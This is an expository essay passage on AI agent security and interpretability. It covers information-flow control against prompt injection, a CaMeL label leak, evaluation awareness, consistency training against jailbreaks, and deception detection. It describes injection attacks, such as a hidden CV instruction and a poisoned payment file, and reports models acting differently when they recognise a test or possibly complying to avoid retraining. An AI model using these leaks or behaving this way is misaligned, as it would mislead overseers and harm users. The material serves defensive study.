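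Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the idea with an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Each email has a label that lists its permitted readers, and anything the agent writes after reading both may go only to people on both lists:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

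The software therefore won't send Marco a reply automatically, whatever the reply contains.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES at Microsoft that uses secrecy labels of this kind alongside integrity labels. Anything derived from an untrusted source is itself untrusted. If the model read every tool result directly, one untrusted email would make its whole conversation untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding the text. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague, it proceeds as follows:

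1. The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, asks for the emails.
2. FIDES stores their untrusted text in memory and shows the planner only the name of a variable.
3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable's contents. FIDES stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
4. The planner asks to send that variable to the colleague.
5. Ordinary code checks the labels. The planner chose the tool and the recipient from trusted text alone, so the code allows the call.

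An email's instruction to send everything to a stranger can't affect the planner's choice, because the planner never reads it, but it could still corrupt the summary.

Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's output to "true" or "false", and a policy may then let the planner act on that output. An attacker can still influence the planner's decision, but only by changing this one-bit output.

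Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full noninterference. It covers the data that moves through a given sequence of tool calls but not what the choice of sequence reveals. It would rule out copying the 14-bit number into a public message, but an agent could still call one tool when the number is large and another when it is small, which reveals one bit to anyone who can see the calls. They consider full noninterference too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

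The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated environments. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent after the researchers excluded cases they judged harmless or wrongly scored. The table gives the share of user tasks each agent completed without attacks.

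| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more with the reasoning model o1. It did worse on the travel tasks, where the policies allow many tools in untrusted conversations and GPT-4o had difficulty using the variables.

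The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the checks began with correct information about where attacks would come from. The researchers had labelled a data field untrusted if some attack in the benchmark used it. The experiment also left out the restriction to answers such as "true" or "false", so it doesn't show how safe that kind of release is.

### Writing the plan before reading the data

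CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python, and an interpreter runs the program. A second model, without tools, processes untrusted data. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a policy allows or denies each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. But *SPA* points out that this protection depends on people writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

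It also depends on the interpreter tracking labels correctly. Garby and colleagues found a leak that is easy to miss. In outline, the program does this with a secret bank balance:

1. Set two variables, "tmp" and "rich", to true.
2. If the balance is above a threshold, set "tmp" to false.
3. If "tmp" is true, set "rich" to false.
4. If "rich" is true, send an email.

CaMeL would block an email that depended directly on the balance. But when the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 3, so CaMeL never marks "rich" as secret and allows the email. When the balance is low, the program sends no email, so the recipient can tell whether the balance is high by whether an email arrives. The leak depends on an instruction that did not run, and a monitor that tracks only the current run has no record of that instruction.

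CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

### A proof for every agent in a language

To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and conversation has a label. A program can branch off a temporary conversation or clear the current one, so programmers can separate planning from reading wherever they need to. If a secret determines whether the program adds a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the program. Relabelling the conversation as secret would not be enough, because it would remain public in the runs where the program added nothing.

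Their main theorem is that every LLMbda program satisfies the probabilistic, termination-insensitive form of noninterference, including programs that run code the model has just written. The proof uses a hypothetical second interpreter that skips any computation once its label hides it from the observer. This interpreter gives the same probabilities whatever the hidden inputs are, and it makes each visible result at least as likely as the real interpreter does. Its probabilities therefore serve as the ω in the definition.

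Endorsement means treating untrusted data as trusted. This gives up some integrity, but another theorem guarantees that it can't cause secrets to leak.

The researchers proved all of this in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and also proved that the behavior of the interpreter that runs the agents matches the theory. The proof doesn't cover the network call to the model, and it treats the model as an unknown source of responses with fixed probabilities. The theorems also assume that all data sources are part of the program, and they can't guarantee that the data labels are correct or that the tools have the right checks.

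Garby and colleagues tested an agent called Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It writes a plan, practises in an artificial environment until the plan works, and only then runs it on the benchmark's data. They combined 16 tasks with 9 attacks and ran each pair three times on three models. Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
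|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are at least about 20 points. The comparison is also uneven, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the model endorse untrusted data in its plans. Without endorsement, its score with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2%. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed actions that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan in advance was usually enough to stop the attack.

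Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan endorsed them. No label could distinguish the resulting payment from the one the user wanted.

### Why the model's goals don't matter to the proof

These proofs make almost no assumptions about the model. Costa and colleagues treat it as an arbitrary function from conversations to responses, and Garby and colleagues treat it as an arbitrary probability distribution over responses. The label on a response depends on what went into the conversation, and the check runs in ordinary code outside the model. The theorems therefore hold whether the model has the goal of revealing the secret, the goal of protecting it, or indeterminate goals. They also hold whichever algorithm best describes the network.

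Whether information-flow control protects against a model with harmful goals depends on the policy. An integrity policy stops outsiders from steering the agent, but such a model can choose a harmful action after reading only trusted text. The action will pass the check because Costa and colleagues count the model itself as trusted.

A secrecy policy does constrain such a model if the policy has no exceptions the model can use. One of Microsoft's example policies allows any message that the agent writes in a trusted conversation, because no prompt injection could have caused it. A model could still leak a secret through this exception. Developers could close it by checking that every message goes only to permitted readers, but then the agent could not share a secret when the user asks it to.

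The labels also cover only data that enters the conversation. If the model memorised a secret in training, it can repeat the secret in a response that the software labels public.

### Permitted harm and wrong labels

Even a perfectly enforced policy allows harm through permitted channels. An agent allowed to send summaries to a manager can send a misleading one. An attacker who controls a single true-or-false answer can make the agent book an unwanted meeting, and may do serious damage if the policy lets such an answer trigger a payment. Observers may also learn secrets from the timing or size of network traffic, which FIDES does not model.

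If the labels are wrong, the guarantee protects the wrong things. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its addresses, although its recipients may have shared it more widely. Microsoft and GitHub label files from private code repositories as trusted, so the checks would not catch malicious instructions that an employee had copied into one. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could turn untrusted data into trusted data when a program inserted it into a longer string. (What anyone has to know about the data to label it correctly is a separate question.)

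### When everything becomes tainted

These controls are hard to use in practice because restrictions accumulate. Once the agent in Microsoft's example has read both emails, it can't automatically answer Marco, even about lunch, because the label on its reply still excludes him. Engineers call these inherited restrictions taint, which can spread to nearly everything the model writes in a long conversation. Garby and colleagues cite a system from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) that completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them.

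Much of this loss is unnecessary. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES-style tracking on 140 scenarios in which no data passed from the source to the sensitive action, and the tracking raised an alarm in 94 of them. The tracking also missed 23 of 40 cases in which the data affected an action only by influencing a decision, which is the kind of flow that explicit secrecy leaves out.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that developers can limit the spread by giving sensitive tools to separate agents. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for an approved way to continue when a check blocks an action, instead of abandoning the task. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. That result holds only for the policies tested, and each approved way to continue is another permitted channel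 that someone has to define correctly.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. Labels spread widely because the software treats everything the model writes as possibly affected by everything it reads. Relaxing that assumption safely would require measuring how inputs influence outputs through the model itself.

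## Noninterference inside a network

The two-run test for noninterference applies to any program, and a neural network is a program. Developers would especially like a model to pass it for whether someone is testing it, because tests are misleading if the model behaves differently in them. Let t be 1 in a test and 0 in real use, let x be everything the model receives, and let M(y | t, x) be the probability of response y. The claim "whether the model is being tested makes no difference to what it does" then becomes

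M(y | 1, x) = M(y | 0, x) for every x and y.

Taken literally, this is trivially true. A language model's only input is the text x, so if the same text appears in a test and in real use, each response has the same probability both times. The worry is that tests and real use supply different texts, and that the model can use the differences to distinguish the two.

### No switch to flip

A model can infer from almost anything that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus, while looking for information in a long text, said that an out-of-place statement was probably a test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, researchers used a tool that translates activations into words to examine a simulated conversation with a lonely user. Nobody had mentioned a grader, but the tool described the activations as representing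 "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

A more useful claim compares texts. Let R be a set of pairs (x, x′) that differ in how much they look like a test but agree in everything that ought to matter. The claim is that, for every pair in R,

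½ Σ |M(y | x) − M(y | x′)| ≤ δ,

where the sum runs over all responses y and δ is the tolerance. The left side is 0 if the two texts give every response the same probability and 1 if they have no possible response in common.

Choosing R is now the difficult part. Replacing an invented company with a real one makes a scenario look less like a test, but it also changes who would be harmed. Removing a suspiciously convenient password may also remove the temptation that the test was about. An engineer can change a program's secret number without changing its public input, but a scenario has no separate piece of text that someone could change to alter only whether it looks like a test.

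Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In some transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flagged, the model's activations seemed to represent the situation as a fake environment that tested whether the model would refuse, and the model complied anyway. A model that does this could cause harm if it mistook real use for a test.

### Pairs that differ in one marked cue

Some cues can be changed without changing the rest of the input. Anthropic asked Claude models to grade transcripts of bad behaviour and told them either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another developer's model had. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when they were labelled as Claude's. This result measures average behaviour over one set of transcripts.

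Developers can also train a model to respond alike to both members of a pair. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did this for two kinds of cue. One was a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, and the other was a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse. Each pair consists of a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which adds the cue. They compared two methods:

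- Output training. The original model answers the clean prompt, and training makes that answer y more likely on the wrapped prompt by minimising −log M(y | wrapped).
- Activation training. Training minimises the average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖², where h is the model's activations and h₀ is those of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

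The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Measure | Before training | Output training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not adopt the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Fulfils harmful requests with a jailbreak | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful, first test | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful, second test | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

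Output training nearly eliminated the effect of the jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Both methods helped more against wrong suggestions in the open model Gemma 2 27B, which avoided them 70.4% of the time before training, 80.0% after output training and 82.4% after activation training.

When Irpan and colleagues used output training to make Gemma 3 4B respond alike to the two prompts, the activations on those prompts moved further apart. Output training therefore supports a claim about behaviour only. Activation training does constrain the mechanism, but it reduces the average distance between activations without forcing it to zero. The evidence for both methods covers only the test prompts, which included some jailbreaks that were not used in training.

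A developer could use the same methods on pairs that differ in a sentence such as "this is a simulated environment". Irpan and colleagues did not try this, and it would be risky. Training copies the model's behaviour on the clean prompt to the other prompt, so they kept only pairs where that behaviour was safe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment. A model could also learn to ignore the marked sentence but still respond to the many cues that nobody marked.

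### Changing the recognition itself

Researchers can look inside the network for the result of the inference instead of listing cues. If a direction v in the activations a carries "this is a test", they can replace a with a − cv, for some strength c. This acts as a rough switch for that information, so they can see whether behaviour changes while the text stays the same.

According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic suppressed features related to evaluations before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, as well as directions obtained by contrasting prompts that presented a scenario as fictional or real. The model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and misaligned responses sometimes became more common. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects in honeypots (scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour) and in longer audits. The Longterm Wiki reports that in one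 such experiment, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

In later models, suppression affected some behaviors more than others. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in Claude Mythos Preview it increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a commentary on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also reports the largest increases in cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts.

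These results are about mechanism, because they show that something in the suppressed directions affects the output. They count against noninterference only if what affects the output is recognition of a test. In one Mythos Preview transcript, a readout of the activations described an "adversarial safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". If a single direction represents both suspicion of a test and suspicion of the user, suppressing it could make the model more willing to help a malicious user, even if recognising tests had no effect by itself. That would be consistent with the effect being concentrated in cooperation with misuse.

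A null result would be even weaker, because the network might carry the same information in directions the researchers didn't change, as it might after a concept is erased. Either result holds only for the scenarios they tested.

### Proofs about every pair of inputs

Formal verification can cover pairs that nobody has run. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, verified small networks by joining two copies, as engineers do to prove noninterference for ordinary programs. One of their properties is fairness. They divide each input into a sensitive attribute s, such as gender, and the remaining attributes n. A network f is fair if, for every pair of inputs,

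s ≠ s′, n ≈ n′ and confidence(f(s, n)) > κ imply class(f(s, n)) = class(f(s′, n′)).

The confidence threshold κ is necessary because any network that sorts inputs into classes has borderline cases, where a tiny change in n is enough to change the class.

The networks had up to 50 units. For one that rated credit risk, the researchers proved in about 10 seconds that gender never changed a classification made with confidence above 0.5. For one that predicted reoffending, they found in 26 seconds a pair of inputs showing that ethnicity could change the classification at a confidence of 0.969. It took them almost three hours to prove that ethnicity never changed a classification made with confidence above 0.999. A proof with such a high threshold can cover very few predictions, since it doesn't apply to any made with lower confidence.

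Much of the difficulty comes from bounding the two runs separately. Suppose a unit adds two inputs between 0 and 1, and each input differs by at most 0.1 between the runs. The unit's value lies between 0 and 2 in both runs, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 2. Bounding the difference directly gives a maximum of 0.2, and applying ReLU to both values cannot increase it. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues used this idea in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) to prove that small changes to any input do not change a confident classification. (A zonotope is a geometric shape that encloses all the values a layer can take.) They verified networks with 500 ReLU units in a layer, or with six layers of 50, and gave 15 units as the previous limit.

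Current methods are far from able to verify noninterference in language models. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that even properties of single runs are hard to verify beyond a few million units. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) continues the work on pairs of inputs, also for plain feed-forward networks.

These proofs concern behaviour, although the verifier works from the weights. They hold for every pair in the stated range, which is much more than any test can show. But someone has to define the pairs. The credit network has a column for gender, so the researchers could change gender and hold the other columns nearly fixed. The proof doesn't rule out that the network responds to other columns that correlate with gender. For recognition of tests, there is no column to change, and the concern is entirely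 that the network responds to cues that correlate with being tested.

### Measuring the influence of a span of text

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing labels of information-flow control with Geometric Information Flow, which estimates how strongly a span of the prompt influences the next token.

The measure starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the network's input. Add random Gaussian noise U with variance τ to every number in the span's embeddings, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and let Y be the next token. The target is the mutual information I(U; Y) between the noise and the token. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model, so Štorek and colleagues use

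GIF = ½ log det(I + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

Here, I is the identity matrix, J describes how the network's last internal state changes with the span's embeddings, and W turns that state into a score for each token. F weights changes in the scores by how much they change the probabilities.

With two possible tokens and one noisy number, M is p(1 − p)s², where p is the probability of the first token and s is the rate at which its log odds change with the number. If p = 0.5, s = 2 and τ = 0.01, then M = 1 and the flow is ½ log₂ 1.01, or about 0.007 bits. If p = 0.999 with the same s, the flow is about 250 times smaller. A span that has made the model almost certain of its next token can therefore have a low score, because small changes to the span now have little effect on the prediction.

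"Locally sound" means that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. For small enough noise, the measure doesn't understate the flow by more than this error. The proof, which Štorek and colleagues checked in Lean, assumes that the network behaves almost linearly close to the given prompt. It establishes nothing about replacing the span with different words. Suppose a model reveals a secret only when the prompt contains the right password. Slightly altering the embedding of a wrong password may change almost nothing, so the flow is close to zero, but a different password would change the response completely.

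The measure is more useful for finding which text drove an action. In one example, an applicant with two years of JavaScript experience hides an instruction in a CV to recommend hiring them at $200,000, and an agent follows it. The estimated flow into the recommendation was 82 bits from the hidden instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from neutral text.

To test this more widely, the researchers ranked input tokens by their influence on each action and counted how many of the top 50 belonged to an attack or to private information. They knew in advance which tokens these were. The table shows how well this count separated runs with a violation from runs without one, measured by AUROC averaged over six models.

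| Method | AgentDojo (attacks) | MSB (attacks) | AgentDAM (privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Information Flow | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity of the chosen token's score | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attention | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The simpler sensitivity method did almost as well at this cutoff, so the main advantage of the new measure here is its theorem. Štorek and colleagues also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could compute the flows on behalf of a model 200 times larger and from a different family, with almost no loss in detection. This reduces the computation the method needs, but it also suggests that the scores reflect the text at least as much as the workings of a particular network.

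Although the calculation uses the network's internals, its result describes only behaviour close to a single prompt. It bounds how much a span affects the output without showing how that effect passes through the network. In studying whether a model recognises tests, the calculation could rank the cues that influenced an action, but a low score for each cue would not show that the cues have little effect together.

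### Which influence to permit

Even a perfect measure of influence would not settle how much influence to allow, and the right amount is often more than zero. A model should respond differently when it infers that a user is a child. If it has good evidence that a database is a disposable copy, it may reasonably delete records that it should otherwise protect. If someone asks whether the conversation looks like a test, an honest answer has to depend on whether it does look like one.

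One remedy is to narrow the output and permit specified information to affect it, much as declassification does for ordinary software. Let g(y) record only the consequential part of a response, such as whether it deletes a file, and let r(x) be what trusted text states about the environment. The claim becomes

r(x) = r(x′) implies P(g(Y) | x) = P(g(Y) | x′) for every pair in R.

The model may then delete files because its operator has said they are copies, but not because the file names look invented. Its output may also include any suspicions, because g ignores them. This is still a claim about behaviour, so developers can test it with paired prompts.

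Sometimes the permitted and forbidden influences come from the same text. The CV should affect the hiring recommendation by supplying evidence about the applicant's experience, but not by giving the agent an order. Štorek and colleagues deal with this by passing the most influential spans to another language model, which judges whether the action breaks the policy. A claim about mechanism would instead specify the permitted paths through the network. Let B be the activations on the forbidden paths, and let B(x′) be their values when the network runs on x′. The claim is then

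M(y | x, B ← B(x′)) = M(y | x) for every y and every pair in R,

where the arrow means overwriting those activations and leaving the other paths as they were. This can reveal an influence that paired prompts miss. If recognising a test makes a model more cautious by one path and more reckless by another, the two effects may cancel in the output.

An experiment by Irpan and colleagues shows why the list of paths has to be complete. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote the activations with those from the same prompts without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time without overwriting, 65% when one layer was overwritten, and 86% when every layer was. The suggestion evidently reached the output partly by paths that bypassed the one layer.

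Overwriting every layer blocks permitted influences along with forbidden ones. A path-specific claim needs a narrower B, which is possible only if the network keeps the two kinds of influence at least partly separate. If the same activations encode both that the conversation is a test and that the user is trying to manipulate the model, no choice of B can block the first piece of information without also blocking the second.

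## Whether these claims need labels for what the network represents

To forbid some paths through a network and permit others, developers have to know which activations carry the recognition of a test. "Recognition of a test" is a feature label, and it describes what those activations are about. A claim that was meant to avoid content therefore seems to depend on it after all. A short argument extends this suspicion to every mechanism-level safety claim:

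1. A safety claim has to mark some computations as dangerous.
2. It marks them by their relation to things outside the network, such as outcomes, people or secrets.
3. To relate an internal state to such things is to give it content.
4. So every safety claim attributes content to the network's states.

If the argument works, claims about mechanisms may have the same problem as claims about goals. In CoinRun, the training record did not determine whether the agent's goal was to reach the coin or the wall. Similarly, perhaps nothing determines whether an activation represents tests or suspicious users.

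### Whether the premises hold

A complete safety argument has to include a claim about what is dangerous, but not every claim in it has to mention danger. A bound on opaque serial depth only limits the number of arithmetic steps. To connect the bound to danger, someone must add that a particular harmful plan would need more steps than the bound allows. Similarly, in Hubinger's conditions, A(M) describes the model and a further premise connects A(M) to the absence of catastrophe. That premise is about the world, but it need not mention what the model's states represent.

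The second premise fails for mechanistic anomalies, at least on the surface. Suppose the owner of the vault sends a contractor the network, 10,000 numbered files as the trusted set, and a formal definition of "same mechanism". The contractor could report that file 10,001 is anomalous without knowing that the files have anything to do with diamonds. People chose the files because they believed nobody had tampered with the cameras, and if they were wrong, the detector will miss what it should catch. But their belief is about the files, not about any activation.

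Christiano's detector gave different verdicts depending on whether it counted the locks and alarms as one mechanism or 200. Shagrir's master argument suggests that settling such groupings may require content, which would bring content back in through the definition of "same mechanism". But a detector can also group cases by a numerical threshold, as the one based on shared weights does. Such a threshold doesn't depend on what the network represents, though it may be arbitrary.

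Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives a practical reason to postpone labels. A monitor that reads activations is built to detect a concept someone specified beforehand, such as insecure code. An anomaly detector flags unusual inputs first, and people can then label them and use the labels to improve the monitor.

The third premise is the weakest. A crack in a dam is dangerous because of the town below, and an engineer's report relates the crack to the town, but the crack isn't about the town. Theories differ on what else a state needs to have content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that existing theories rest mainly on the information a state carries and how the system uses it, two of the criteria that Harding turned into tests. Many philosophers now combine the two, because theories based only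 on information work poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and theories based only on use often leave content indeterminate.

On an undemanding theory of representation, even a thermostat represents the temperature, and nearly any causal claim about an activation implies that the activation represents something. The causal claim is true or false even if it is unsettled what the activation represents. On a demanding theory, causal relations aren't enough for representation, so a claim that mentions only causal relations doesn't attribute any content to the activation.

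A claim can contain a label without being indeterminate. For example, the invented CoinRun claim about mechanism was that holding fixed the activations from which a probe can decode the coin's position barely changes the agent's moves. The label "coin's position" comes from the game's program, which stores the coordinates that researchers use to train the probe. The trained probe is a list of numbers, and the claim could be restated using those numbers without mentioning coins.

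Suppose every coin in the game is a yellow disc and every yellow disc is a coin. Replacing "the coin's position" with "the yellow disc's position" in a claim about a probe doesn't change the training data, the probe or the result, so a true claim stays true. But "the agent wants the coin" might be true while "the agent wants the yellow disc" is false. Philosophers call a sentence extensional if replacing a term with another that picks out the same things never changes whether the sentence is true. The indeterminacy in CoinRun concerned sentences that are not extensional. A mechanism-level claim avoids that indeterminacy if its labels only pick out data, though it needs more careful labels if it also covers inputs with silver coins.

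Another reply is to accept the conclusion and look at where the labels are applied. An engineer who marks an email as secret relies on a list of permitted readers, and anyone who doubts the label can check the list. Kripke's sceptical question about what makes "secret" mean secret, rather than some quus-like alternative, applies to every word in every engineering report, so it gives no special reason to distrust claims about networks. There is no comparable list for checking a network's goal, because nobody stipulated the goal and the rewards in training fit several candidates.

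This reply is convincing for labels on data that engineers control. It is less convincing for a label such as "looks like a test", because no database records which texts look like tests. Labels on inputs and outputs also fail to cover some harms, such as the misleading summary that an information-flow policy permits.

### The case for attributing content

Some researchers think safety work should attribute content to networks. Chalmers argues for propositional interpretability, which explains what a system does in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities. A list of active concepts isn't enough for safety, because "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a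 war.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging" as a long-term challenge. A thought-logging program would take a description of a network's computation and list the network's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log might therefore include only attitudes that are active at the time.

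Existing methods are far from this. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advises people who want to see it to fly there. But when they prompted the edited model with "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Probes can read the positions of pieces on a game board, but training them requires knowing the true positions, and it isn't clear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

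Content may also depend on a network's surroundings. Many philosophers hold that "water" would refer to a different substance on a planet whose seas held some other liquid, even if the speakers there were internally identical to us. If so, two identical copies of a network could have different beliefs in different surroundings, and examining the networks alone would not reveal the difference. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or using only content that depends only on internal states. Mechanism-level claims avoid this problem if they describe only the network, since both copies compute their outputs in the same way.

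Chalmers argues that even if an algorithm explains everything a network does, people may be unable to follow the explanation, and it may miss generalisations and fail to show why the system acted. But he allows that algorithms will often predict behaviour better, which favours mechanism-level claims because safety claims are mostly predictions. Missing generalisations is still a weakness. If a network could deceive its overseers by a dozen different mechanisms, a claim that excludes eleven of them still allows deception by the twelfth, whereas "it does not deceive its overseers" would cover them all.

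*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that better knowledge of algorithms will probably not be enough to detect such deception. To call a system strategically deceptive is to attribute beliefs and aims to it, and nobody knows in general how those correspond to algorithms. The essay describes several possibilities:

- One variable corresponds to one state. Some models have a direction in their activations that reliably makes them refuse a request, so "the model has decided to refuse" can be read from that direction.
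- A state consists of many simpler states, or the network stores the same fact in several slightly different ways.
- A state has no separate counterpart. A chess program that searches a tree of moves knows, in some sense, that one move is better than another, but no single part of the algorithm contains that knowledge.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. Looking for deception among a network's variables could be the same mistake. The essay suggests studying the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling oneself and other people, in the hope that these are easier to find.

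Researchers would also struggle to test a detector. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that testing one requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and argue that researchers lack them. A model that writes something false may be lying, but it may also be mistaken or playing a part.

Even without such examples, researchers can compare two interpretations of the same behaviour. Suppose a model fulfils a request it would normally refuse, after reading that its developer will retrain it if it refuses. It may be protecting its goals from retraining, or doing what it thinks the researchers expect. Researchers can vary the consequences while keeping what they seem to expect fixed, and then do the reverse. An interpretation that predicts the results of many such tests deserves some confidence. But researchers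 can only compare interpretations that someone has thought of, and these tests can't distinguish between two that always predict the same behaviour, as in CoinRun.

### Explanations that nobody can read

The opposite view is that people can check a network without understanding its states. For example, the explanations behind ARC's estimates would not need labels for their parts, because only an algorithm would have to read them.

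The claim "the probability of a catastrophic output is below p" needs a definition of a catastrophic output, but the explanation behind the estimate can remain unlabelled. The computer proof of the four colour theorem is a precedent. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match, and computers proved it by checking far more cases than anyone could work through by hand. Anyone can understand the theorem, and mathematicians can examine the program that checked the cases. The theorem's terms, such as "region" and "colour", have to mean something to people, but the steps of the proof don't.

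Unlike a correct proof, a mechanistic estimate can be wrong. People who can't read the explanation can't notice what it omits, so their confidence would have to come from a theory of when the estimates succeed or a record of success on networks whose behaviour researchers can measure directly.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) says he dislikes, on aesthetic grounds, computer proofs that people can't understand, and feels the same about leaving interpretability to AI. He worries more about whether people should trust the AI that does the auditing. There may be ways around this, but he thinks many would make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods.

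### The hope of checking every feature

Olah wants to establish claims such as "a model will never lie", which must hold in the worst case and on inputs unlike those in training. He suggests that a complete set of features might allow this, because going through the whole set would in some sense cover all of the model's behaviour. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

The main tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units, with each feature spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that approximates a list of activations x as a sum of a few feature directions:

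x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each d is a direction, each z is a number, zero or above, that measures how active the feature is, and b is a constant. A common training method minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so nearly every z is 0 on any given input. Chalmers describes an autoencoder for the model Claude 3 Sonnet that has 34 million features, of which about 100 are active at a time. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it makes the model talk about the bridge constantly.

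Going through a list of features would establish that a model never lies only if the list were complete, but the list depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other autoencoder pointed in nearly the same direction. Two autoencoders trained on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features, while two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good labels, such as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", so any single list misses features that people could have understood.

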